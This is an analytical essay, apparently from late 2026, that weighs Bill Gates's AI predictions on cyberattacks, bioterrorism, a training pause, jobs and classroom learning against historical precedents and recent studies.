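AI that finds software flaws helps those who can act on its findings. Microsoft and Mozilla have engineers to write patches and can push updates to most of their users automatically. A volunteer project or a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment faces attackers who use AI but gets much less help from it in defending itself. Fast updating also has risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, which is why careful organisations test patches before installing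 them. Gates has become less optimistic. He told an Axios event in December 2026 that he would be "stunned" by any week in the next several years without a significant cyberattack in the news (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*).

### Biological weapons

Gates's 2023 essay mentions bioterrorism in one sentence, as another threat that bad actors will keep working on and defenders must keep up with. He had spent years explaining why it differs from other threats. In the speech published as the Gates Foundation's *Munich Security Conference* (2017), he said a vaccine won't help "if a pathogen has already spread out of control". In remarks quoted in IBTimes UK's *Bio-terrorism is a bigger threat than nuclear war, warns Bill Gates*, he said that someone using nuclear weapons would probably stop after killing 100 million people, but "Smallpox won't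 stop." In the Gates Foundation's *Shattuck Lecture Innovation for Pandemics* (2018), he told doctors that even the American response to a widespread attack would be insufficient.

Covid shows how slow the biological equivalent of patching software is. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, nearly eleven months after the genome came out. By the end of 2020, the official death toll was close to two million, and a year later about half the world still hadn't had a full course of vaccine. Testing, manufacturing and injecting the vaccine took far longer than designing it, and AI can do less to speed up those steps.

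Governments and vaccine funders now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Suppose they manage it, and that infections double every week from a starting point of 1,000:

100 ÷ 7 ≈ 14 doublings, and 1,000 × 2¹⁴ ≈ 16 million infections

People would slow the spread by keeping apart, as they did in 2020, at great cost. But the vaccine, the equivalent of a software patch, would arrive after millions of infections, and billions of people would still need to receive it.

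The history of bioterrorism looks reassuring because there have been so few attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and apparently killed nobody, though it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI blamed a scientist at an army laboratory. Lack of skill has been the main barrier, so the danger from AI depends a lot on whether it can supply that skill.

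The best test so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), in which 153 people with little experience attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet. Most people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks. About 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help might have been worthless or might have more than doubled a beginner's chances.

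Evidence about earlier models can't settle what later ones do, and AI companies have become more worried about the later ones. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as reaching the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns help with known weapons. In November the company judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic is judging its own products, and its judgements rest on what the models can do in tests, not on what a malicious beginner has managed with them.

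Gates has gone further than the companies. In January 2026 he said that an AI-designed weapon made by a non-government group with open-source tools was a greater risk than a natural pandemic (Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*). *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September he was saying AI had crossed danger thresholds in both biology and hacking early in the year, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane". *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) takes its title from a warning he gave the same month. Nobody has published evidence that a beginner could cause anything like that with today's models. But people found out how bad WannaCry was by living through it, and it would be too dangerous to learn about engineered pandemics in the same way. Precautions such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which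 many suppliers do voluntarily, have to come before proof.

### The argument over a pause

In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Gates disagreed, telling ABC in May that to "pause the good guys" without pausing everyone else would probably backfire (Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*). He made the same point about cybercriminals in his July essay.

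This inference assumes that criminals make progress on their own, and mostly they don't. Training a leading model costs far more than any hacking gang can spend, so they use models that companies have built, as the British agency found. If the companies stopped, the criminals' supply of better models would stop too. Gates's argument does work against a pause that covers only some companies. If the American laboratories had stopped alone, developers of open-weight models elsewhere would have kept going, and criminals could have downloaded the results while defenders stood still. But the letter's signatories had asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers, with a government moratorium if the companies refused. Gates was arguing against a weaker proposal than the one they had made. (He was right to doubt that it would happen. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the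 day after Gates's essay came out.)

Geoffrey Hinton gave a better reason for not signing the letter. He argued that people in China wouldn't stop and that outsiders would struggle to verify whether they had. But the letter covered only the largest training runs, which are hard to hide.

Some safety researchers thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign for that reason and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

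A pause in training would also let defenders keep using the models they already have, and in 2026 they have thousands of reported flaws to work through. Gates did something similar in January 2002, when he told Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features after a run of embarrassing attacks. The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and combed through old code. Microsoft didn't face the risk that rivals would use the halt to build something more dangerous, but the example shows that halting new work can help defenders catch up. However, a pause would delay medical and other benefits, and developers might come out of it with enough new chips and ideas to make a sudden jump.

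In his August 2026 essay, Gates wrote that he "would likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but that he didn't expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives against it are too strong (Slashdot, *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*). This is closer to his 2023 position than it first seems, since he objected then to stopping some people and not others. But he has dropped the idea that defenders are better off if everyone keeps going at full speed. According to Gizmodo, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also backed a global body to monitor and pace AI development, as has Demis Hassabis, who recently left as chief executive of Google DeepMind. A credible plan is still missing, and Gates could afford to fund one.

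The longer people wait to stop AI, the harder it becomes. Gates said at the Axios event that AI will increasingly be used to protect power grids and financial systems, and that switching it off could cut the electricity to hospitals. One reason to slow the training of new models rather than rely on an emergency stop is that existing models could keep running.

### Software and pathogens compared

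The harm from hacking shows up early, though some victims never learn that anyone broke in. Security teams can count flaws, exploited flaws and stolen money, and see within months whether the numbers are getting worse. With bioterrorism there is almost nothing to count, and years without a serious attack could mean either that the danger is small or that the first big attack hasn't happened yet.

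People have recovered from every cyberattack so far. A simultaneous attack on a large country's power and water might be different, but engineers could still repair the systems afterwards. Pandemics also end, with help from vaccines, but the deaths they cause can't be reversed. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, and the virus is far less lethal than smallpox.

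Binding rules on software security came late. The European Union began requiring manufacturers to report an exploited flaw within 24 hours of learning about it only in September 2026, nearly 38 years after the Morris worm. Until then, security researchers relied on voluntary practices, such as giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which worked fairly well while attackers moved at human speed. The main rule on bioweapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, came early. It took effect in 1975 and bans the weapons entirely, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret bioweapons programme after joining.

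Hackers constantly adapt, and defenders have always responded with new patches, but AI leaves them less time to do so. Pathogens evolve on their own, as Covid variants did while spreading among vaccinated people, and someone designing a pathogen could also make it evade existing vaccines. Vaccine makers took about nine months to update their shots for the Omicron variant, which was fast for medicine. By comparison, the median exploited software flaw in VulnCheck's data came under attack in 80 days.

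## Personal computers, the Industrial Revolution and jobs

New technology has never caused lasting mass unemployment, and AI hasn't done so yet. But past technological change hurt workers more than Gates suggested in 2023, when he expected AI to change work at least as much as personal computers had but less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution. In Britain, wages lagged behind the new machines' output for about sixty years. In the 2026 data, employers are hiring fewer young people for the jobs AI can do best, at least in the United States and France. This fits both his 2023 forecast and his new, much gloomier one.

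### Britain's sixty-year wage lag

In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen named this lag of wages behind output "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described the misery of English workers. By Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%. If wages had kept pace with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more than they did (1.46 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.30). Between 1840 and 1900 wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123% compared with 90%.

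Allen argues that wages lagged because the new machines made capital scarce and valuable, so profits took a growing share of income. Factory owners reinvested those profits, and after several decades there was enough capital per worker to pull wages up. If he is right, the lag was part of how industrialisation worked. Other historians blame the long war with France and a population that more than doubled, and Gregory Clark's wage series shows earlier gains than Allen's. Few think ordinary workers did well before 1820.

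Handloom weavers did worst. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap, which at first brought the weavers more work and good pay. Then power looms took over the weaving. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by 1850, and those who remained earned a fraction of their old pay. A technology that helps workers at one stage can therefore ruin them at the next, so surveys finding that AI mostly "assists" people don't rule out that it will replace them later.

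Gates's standard in 2023 was whether people came out better off. The British of 1900 clearly had, but wages did not begin to catch up until around 1840, when a weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 60.

### The statistic people get backwards

Optimists about jobs often cite David Autor, an economist at MIT. In a 2024 paper, he and three colleagues compared successive editions of the index that census clerks use to classify the job titles people write on their forms, looking for titles that had appeared since 1940, such as wind turbine technician and conference planner. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940.

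Mark Mills (2026), who writes about technology and energy, reverses this in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, a reply to Gates's August essay. He says Autor documented that some 60% of the job categories of about 1950 have since disappeared. That is a different claim, and it is false, because old occupations mostly shrink or change instead of vanishing. The economist James Bessen examined the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator.

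The correct figure serves Mills better, because his point is that new kinds of work keep appearing. If the share of workers in the old kinds of job fell steadily from 100% to 40% over 78 years, it fell by about 1.2% a year. But the rest of Autor's paper is less encouraging. From 1940 to 1980 most new work was in middle-wage factory and office jobs, but since then it has been split between well-paid professional jobs and badly paid service jobs. Autor and his colleagues also found that automation has been eroding demand for workers faster since 1980, while the technologies that create new work haven't sped up to match.

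### How long the PC took

IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981 at $1,565 without a monitor, more than $5,000 in today's money. About a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984, and about half did by 1997. Productivity, the output from each hour of work, grew disappointingly slowly until the mid-1990s, and the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Two decades is a fair estimate of how long PCs took to change office work, and Gates now uses it too, according to Good Morning America.

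Electricity had been even slower. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The gains came in the 1920s, when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out new buildings around the flow of work.

Gates was right that word processors didn't abolish office work, and spreadsheets didn't abolish accounting either. In 2015 the radio programme *Planet Money* counted about 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980, and about 600,000 more accountants. This is a good result for the country, though a clerk who lost her job at 50 probably didn't become one of the accountants.

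### Gates's case against his own comparison

Gates's first reason for dropping the comparison is that AI can replace thinking. He argues in the abridged August essay that when machines took over farm work, people moved into jobs that needed human thought, but AI can now do that thinking too. In his December letter to Congress, he calls AI the first technology that can think like a human. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that earlier breakthroughs had created more jobs than they eliminated, and that he couldn't believe industry boosters were saying it would happen again. His alarm also comes partly from his own experience. He said only three demonstrations have truly stunned him: the first graphical interface he saw in 1980, ChatGPT in 2022 and, this year, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he considers in a meaningful sense better than he is at the subject he knows best.

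This reason is strong but a little overstated. Earlier machines did replace some thinking. People called "computers" once did sums for a living, but they could move to work that needed language and judgement. The effect on jobs depends on whether AI will also do the new work it creates. Gates himself gives the example of a company that can get a task done by a machine for $10 an hour, and so won't pay a person $20 to do it. People keep their wages only in work that machines do worse or at greater cost, or that customers want a human to do. New kinds of job have always supplied enough of this work, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.

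His second reason is that AI affects every sector at once. American farming fell from about 41% of the workforce in 1900 to 2% in 2000, and people who left the land could go to factories and then offices. Gates expects AI to hit sales, customer support, software and paralegal work early, followed by tasks such as assessing loans and triaging patients. He thinks robots will start competing for some work in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. But he expects programmers to lose fewer jobs than others because cheaper software will create demand for more of it, as long as people remain better at tasks such as design.

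In a passage that Mills quotes, Gates writes that the move from farms to offices took generations, whereas sectors such as law and manufacturing will feel AI's effects over a decade. People don't need to buy a new machine to use AI, because it runs on the phones and computers they already own.

Job losses that happen over a decade are much worse than the same losses spread over a generation, because retirement can absorb fewer of them. If a career lasts forty years, about 2.5% of an occupation retires each year, or about a quarter in a decade.

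- An occupation that halves over forty years shrinks by 1.7% a year. Employers can manage that by not replacing everyone who retires.
- An occupation that halves over ten years shrinks by 6.7% a year. Even if employers hire nobody at all, some people in mid-career have to go.

In the second case, young people also cannot enter the occupation for ten years. Gates adds that most of the new jobs will need skills that take many years to learn, while the jobs at risk are entry-level and mid-level.

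### Mills and Bryson reply

Mills thinks Gates has repeated an old mistake. Between 1910 and 1930, he notes, American carmakers cut labour hours per car nearly fourfold, and steelmakers cut labour hours per ton sevenfold. In the early 1960s President Kennedy called automation the major domestic challenge of the decade and set up an office to deal with it. President Johnson appointed a commission, which Mills credits with the idea of a guaranteed minimum income. The mass unemployment they were preparing for never came, and the rate was below 4% in 1966.

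That episode counts against the view that this time is different. But Mills also says that AI has far to go before it delivers productivity gains on that scale. If he is right, the lack of mass unemployment in 2026 is only weak evidence that AI won't cause it later, because the large gains that might do so haven't happened. His history also starts in 1910, so it leaves out Engels' pause.

Joanna Bryson (2026) posted a quick list of objections, *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"*, the day after Gates's essay appeared. Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had just heard a talk by Svetlana Rujin of the European Central Bank, who is studying whether generative AI is a real break from the internet, or the internet was from the telegraph. Bryson writes that there is no evidence so far that generative AI is such a break. She accepts Gates's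 point about existing devices, but objects that he mentions the Great Depression without saying that financial policy caused it.

She is right about the Depression, though Gates uses it mainly as a measure of how bad unemployment can get. Her point about the internet is weaker, because it relies on a talk about unfinished research and because a real break would be hard to see in economic statistics after less than four years. Her evidence is consistent with Gates being wrong, but also with the effects he expects not having appeared yet.

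### Slow organisations

The most developed case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who counted the election deepfakes of 2024. They mean "normal" in a broad sense that includes electricity and the internet, so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant. (They also argue that people can keep control of AI, a claim that needs different evidence.)

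They separate the stages by which a technology reaches everyday use. In the slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, goes through them with examples:

1. **Invention** produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation** turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Diffusion** is the spread of the products into everyday use. A few people try them first, and then everyone else slowly changes how they work.

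Most AI news covers the first stage, the development of models, and Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. A model can pass a bar exam without any law firm having a product it trusts. Even once a product exists, firms have to change their procedures, contracts, training and liability arrangements, which they do slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electric motors did.

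Their best evidence on use is that headlines report how many people use generative AI, not how many hours they use it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used it, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

More recent figures show the same gap between having AI and depending on it. Nearly 50% of American workers used it by 2025, according to surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). PCs took about sixteen years to reach that level. By early 2026, more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI, according to Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, but most used general-purpose tools for support work such as administration and sales, and the economic effects were still limited. The firms expect bigger productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment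 over the next three years. In Canada, 53.8% of workers in jobs such as medicine and engineering use generative AI, compared with 14.2% in jobs such as the skilled trades, according to Statistics Canada figures in Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI*.

Gates is right that AI has spread faster than PCs did, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most organisations have barely reorganised around it. They disagree about how long that reorganisation will take.

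*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is continuous with past technologies. A slow change can still be a new kind of change. This is a good objection, and it also applies to Gates, who tends to treat speed and novelty as one argument. If AI eventually does most thinking more cheaply than people, the jobs will disappear whether that takes ten years or forty, though the difference matters a great deal to a 25-year-old.

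AI can also spread through new firms, which don't have to reorganise. In the 1920s a manufacturer who wanted to exploit electric motors had to build a new factory, but a small accounting company built around AI can start with a few laptops and undercut an established one. It would still need customers' trust, and new firms in law and medicine would need licences, so AI would spread this way faster in customer support than in surgery.

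It's harder to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they discuss whether their worldview is almost tautological, and they reject support from readers who came round to it because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. This is consistent, because a claim about diffusion shouldn't depend on one model. By the same logic, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute it. But according to a commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. Judging by Gates's reaction, Claude Code seems to come close for programmers, but programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can check much of the work.

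### What payroll records and surveys show

Most discussion of young workers draws on a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

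They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25. Their numbers fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment among young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. It came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it as a helper.

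The 19% shortfall compares two groups of young workers, so it isn't the share who are out of work. Some who would have become programmers may have become electricians instead, which lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If two groups start with 100 workers each and five people switch, the shortfall is nearly 10% (95 ÷ 105 ≈ 0.90), although everyone has a job. In the whole sample, employment at ages 22 to 25 was about 2% below its November 2022 level, while employment in every older group had grown.

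It's also unclear how much of the shortfall AI caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their figures are descriptive. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they account for remote work and the rise in interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, but exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just the end of a pandemic boom.

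A French study gives similar results with different data. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), used administrative records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each job, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact involved. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations, that permanent-contract hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, and that the difference narrows with age. There were about 75,000 fewer such hires a year in the exposed jobs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

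Departures fell as well, by 23% in the most exposed jobs and 6% in the least. Young people were staying in their jobs, so fewer posts opened up. Total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. AI may have started these declines, but worry about the job market could produce much the same pattern, since people who doubt they'll find another job are less likely to resign.

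Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion the same autumn. Its economists used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026, and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or raised the rate at which people leave or lose jobs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. The study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people then.

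| Country and period | Ages | Measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2022 to June 2026 | 22–25 | Full-time employment | down 11% | up 10% |
| France, November 2022 to March 2026 | 21–29 | Hires on permanent contracts | down 28.3% | down 7.5% |
| Canada, 2022 to August 2026 | 15–29 | Hiring rate | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

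The Canadian age group is wider and includes teenagers in shops and restaurants, where immigration and population growth strongly affected competition for work. That might hide a problem among recent graduates. The Bank of Canada found that people looking for work in highly exposed jobs have had more trouble finding it, while the rates at which workers lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal. But it measures the rise in risk from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but they don't show that it has reduced the total number of jobs anywhere.

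Company announcements are weaker evidence. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides can explain what has happened so far. Gates sees the start of a collapse, while Narayanan and Kapoor can see a few early adopters changing whom they hire. Their forecasts differ on what happens to experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues distinguish knowledge people can learn from textbooks, which AI reproduces well, from knowledge they pick up through practice. Young workers have mostly textbook knowledge. If AI stays weak at the practical kind, older workers should keep doing well, although firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually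 run out of seniors. If Gates is right, the gap should spread to people in their thirties and forties, and the Stanford team's monthly dashboard would show it fairly quickly.

Data on hours of AI use would help too. Stable employment in an occupation would be strong evidence for the optimists if AI did a fifth of the work there, but it means very little when AI is used for only 3% of hours. Researchers could also watch job advertisements for new kinds of entry-level work, since the census index that Autor used is far too slow. Some of Gates's predictions have dates. If robots aren't competing with builders and hotel staff by about 2030, or if law and customer service look much the same in 2036, he will have been wrong about the speed.

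Waiting for that evidence is risky. In the December letter, as Marsano reports, Gates admits that the effect on jobs is still relatively small but warns Congress that it will be too late to act once it is much larger. He asks for federal money to track job losses from AI and retrain people, citing Depression-era employment schemes and the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War. Tracking is cheap and useful whoever is right. His proposals to tax AI and reserve some jobs for humans are riskier, because if Mills is right they would slow the growth that pays for everything else.

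### The four questions

Job losses are easy to count, but their causes are hard to identify. Governments publish employment figures every month, but the first harm from AI seems to be that some people are never hired, which redundancy notices don't record. Even with millions of payroll records, the Stanford team can't say how much of the gap is due to AI.

Countries have survived every earlier upheaval and ended up richer, which is a good precedent for survival. But they were slower to correct the harm, and often did so too late for the people who were hurt. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found in 2012 that Canadian graduates who started work in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up, long after the recession had ended. Gates points out that if AI permanently does the work, there is no recovery to wait for.

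Britain was very slow to protect workers during the Industrial Revolution. In 1812 Parliament made the Luddites' machine-breaking punishable by death. The first factory law with proper inspectors came in 1833, about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills, and national unemployment insurance came in 1911. PCs spread slowly enough that schools and employers could adjust without much help. AI reached about half of American workers in under three years, and in December 2026 Gates was still asking Congress to start counting the job losses.

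Employers look for the cheapest legal option, even if they aren't trying to defeat labour laws. Gates notes that American employers pay payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot at once, which encourages them to choose the robot. He wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small chunks of text by which companies meter AI use. Bryson objects that nobody can count robots, and would tax the people making the money instead. Her objection also applies to tokens, because a firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where outsiders can't see how many tokens it uses.

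## Calculators and AI in the classroom

The calculator is a good precedent for AI that explains things to students but a poor one for AI that does their homework. Most children who used calculators in lessons still learned to do sums on paper. Students who ask a chatbot to explain usually learn a bit more than they would without it, but those who let it do the work tend to learn less and don't always notice.

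In 2023 Gates recalled that teachers had disagreed about calculators, but he didn't say who turned out to be right, which researchers have since established fairly well.

### Calculators and paper arithmetic

Hewlett-Packard's first pocket calculator cost $395 in 1972, and by the end of the decade a basic calculator cost about $10. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American body for maths teachers, recommended using calculators in every grade. In April 1986 a group of teachers picketed the council's annual meeting in Washington, demanding that children learn arithmetic before using calculators.

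In a typical experiment of the time, some classes used calculators in maths lessons, others didn't, and all the students took a test before and after. Dennis Roberts reviewed 34 of these studies in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980). He found that calculators helped students compute, especially when students could use them in the test, but he found little evidence that calculators improved understanding.

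*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) pooled 79 reports, and Hembree published the results with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. The average student who used a calculator alongside ordinary teaching got better at paper-and-pencil work, except in Grade 4, when children are nine or ten. Sustained use in that grade seemed to damage basic skills, which gives some support to the protesting teachers' concern about young children. A plausible reason is that American children learn long multiplication and division at about that age, so the calculator was doing the work they were meant to be learning.

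Ellington (2000), also supervised by Dessart, added 53 newer studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* and published her findings in 2003. When students could use calculators in the test, their calculating and problem-solving improved at every grade and ability level, as expected, since the calculators did some of the work. When they could not, their problem-solving still improved. Weaker students and average high-school students also got better at calculating on paper, while the rest showed no change. Ellington had too little data to say whether the skills lasted.

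The result from tests without calculators matters most for Gates's comparison because it shows that students hadn't become dependent on them. The equivalent test for AI is an exam in which students can't use it.

### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such a test in autumn 2023, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty maths classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session the teacher lectured, the students practised, and then they sat an exam on the same concepts without laptops, books or notes. Only the help they had during practice differed:

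- The control group used their textbooks and notes.
- The "GPT Base" group also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same chatbot with hidden instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers. The researchers also supplied it with the correct solutions.

GPT Base students scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. GPT Tutor students scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. Practice scores were therefore a poor measure of how much students had learned.

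The chat logs suggest why. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most GPT Base students asked for the answer and copied it, though the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. These students thought they had learned as much as everyone else. Teachers tend to make the opposite mistake and dismiss AI's advantages, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

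The study covered one subject in one school, with an exam straight after the practice and a model that is now long out of date. The models of 2026 make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but this probably wouldn't have helped the GPT Base group, because students who copy answers miss the practice even when the answers are correct.

### One step or the whole task

A student with a calculator still has to read the problem, decide what to divide by what, and notice if the answer is absurd, while one with a chatbot can photograph the page and copy the result. The trouble Hembree found in Grade 4 classes can now happen in almost any subject at any age.

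*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied AI's effect on learning outside the laboratory, using 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China. Reported AI use there rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were up 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were down 20%. Scores in the entrance exams for college and high school fell by 18% and 24% respectively, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

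Most of the loss was among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers compared the change in their marks with the change among students who never started. This works only if the two groups' marks would have moved in parallel without AI. A teenager who is losing interest in school might turn to a chatbot for that reason, and his marks would have dropped anyway. Students also reported their own start dates. The size of the effect also calls for caution. It is roughly 0.7 standard deviations of the marks within a single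 subject, while a typical educational programme in a randomised trial moves scores by about 0.1. It is believable that AI use lowered marks, but the true loss is probably smaller than the estimate.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning gain from access to ChatGPT. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. In a test without AI straight afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though this evidence is weaker (p = 0.068). They also wrote slightly better essays without help. Part of the immediate gain may be due to cheating, since more students in the AI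 group broke the test rules. Excluding students who admitted breaking them, the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations.

Time spent working probably explains much of the difference between the results in China and Vermont. The Middlebury students had a fixed session, and both groups used nearly all of it, though those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The Chinese students finished early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on millions of records from a commercial learning platform, likewise reports that AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them.

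How students use AI also matters. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that students who had the chatbot write for them produced much better essays in the first session but had no advantage a week later. There were perhaps only seven such students. Better evidence comes from six other experiments they reviewed, in which researchers steered some students away from simply collecting answers, for example with hints or a rule to take notes. In four of the six, those students did better on later tests.

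### Tutors and lasting gains

AI that only coaches should avoid the copying problem, but the longest trial of such a tutor found small gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In their daily remedial maths sessions, some of them used Khanmigo, an AI tutor from Khan Academy, an education non-profit that Gates funds. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. Almost everyone tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they had made a mistake. Gates had already written in 2023 that education software mostly helped students who were already motivated, and that it wasn't yet clear how to interest the others.

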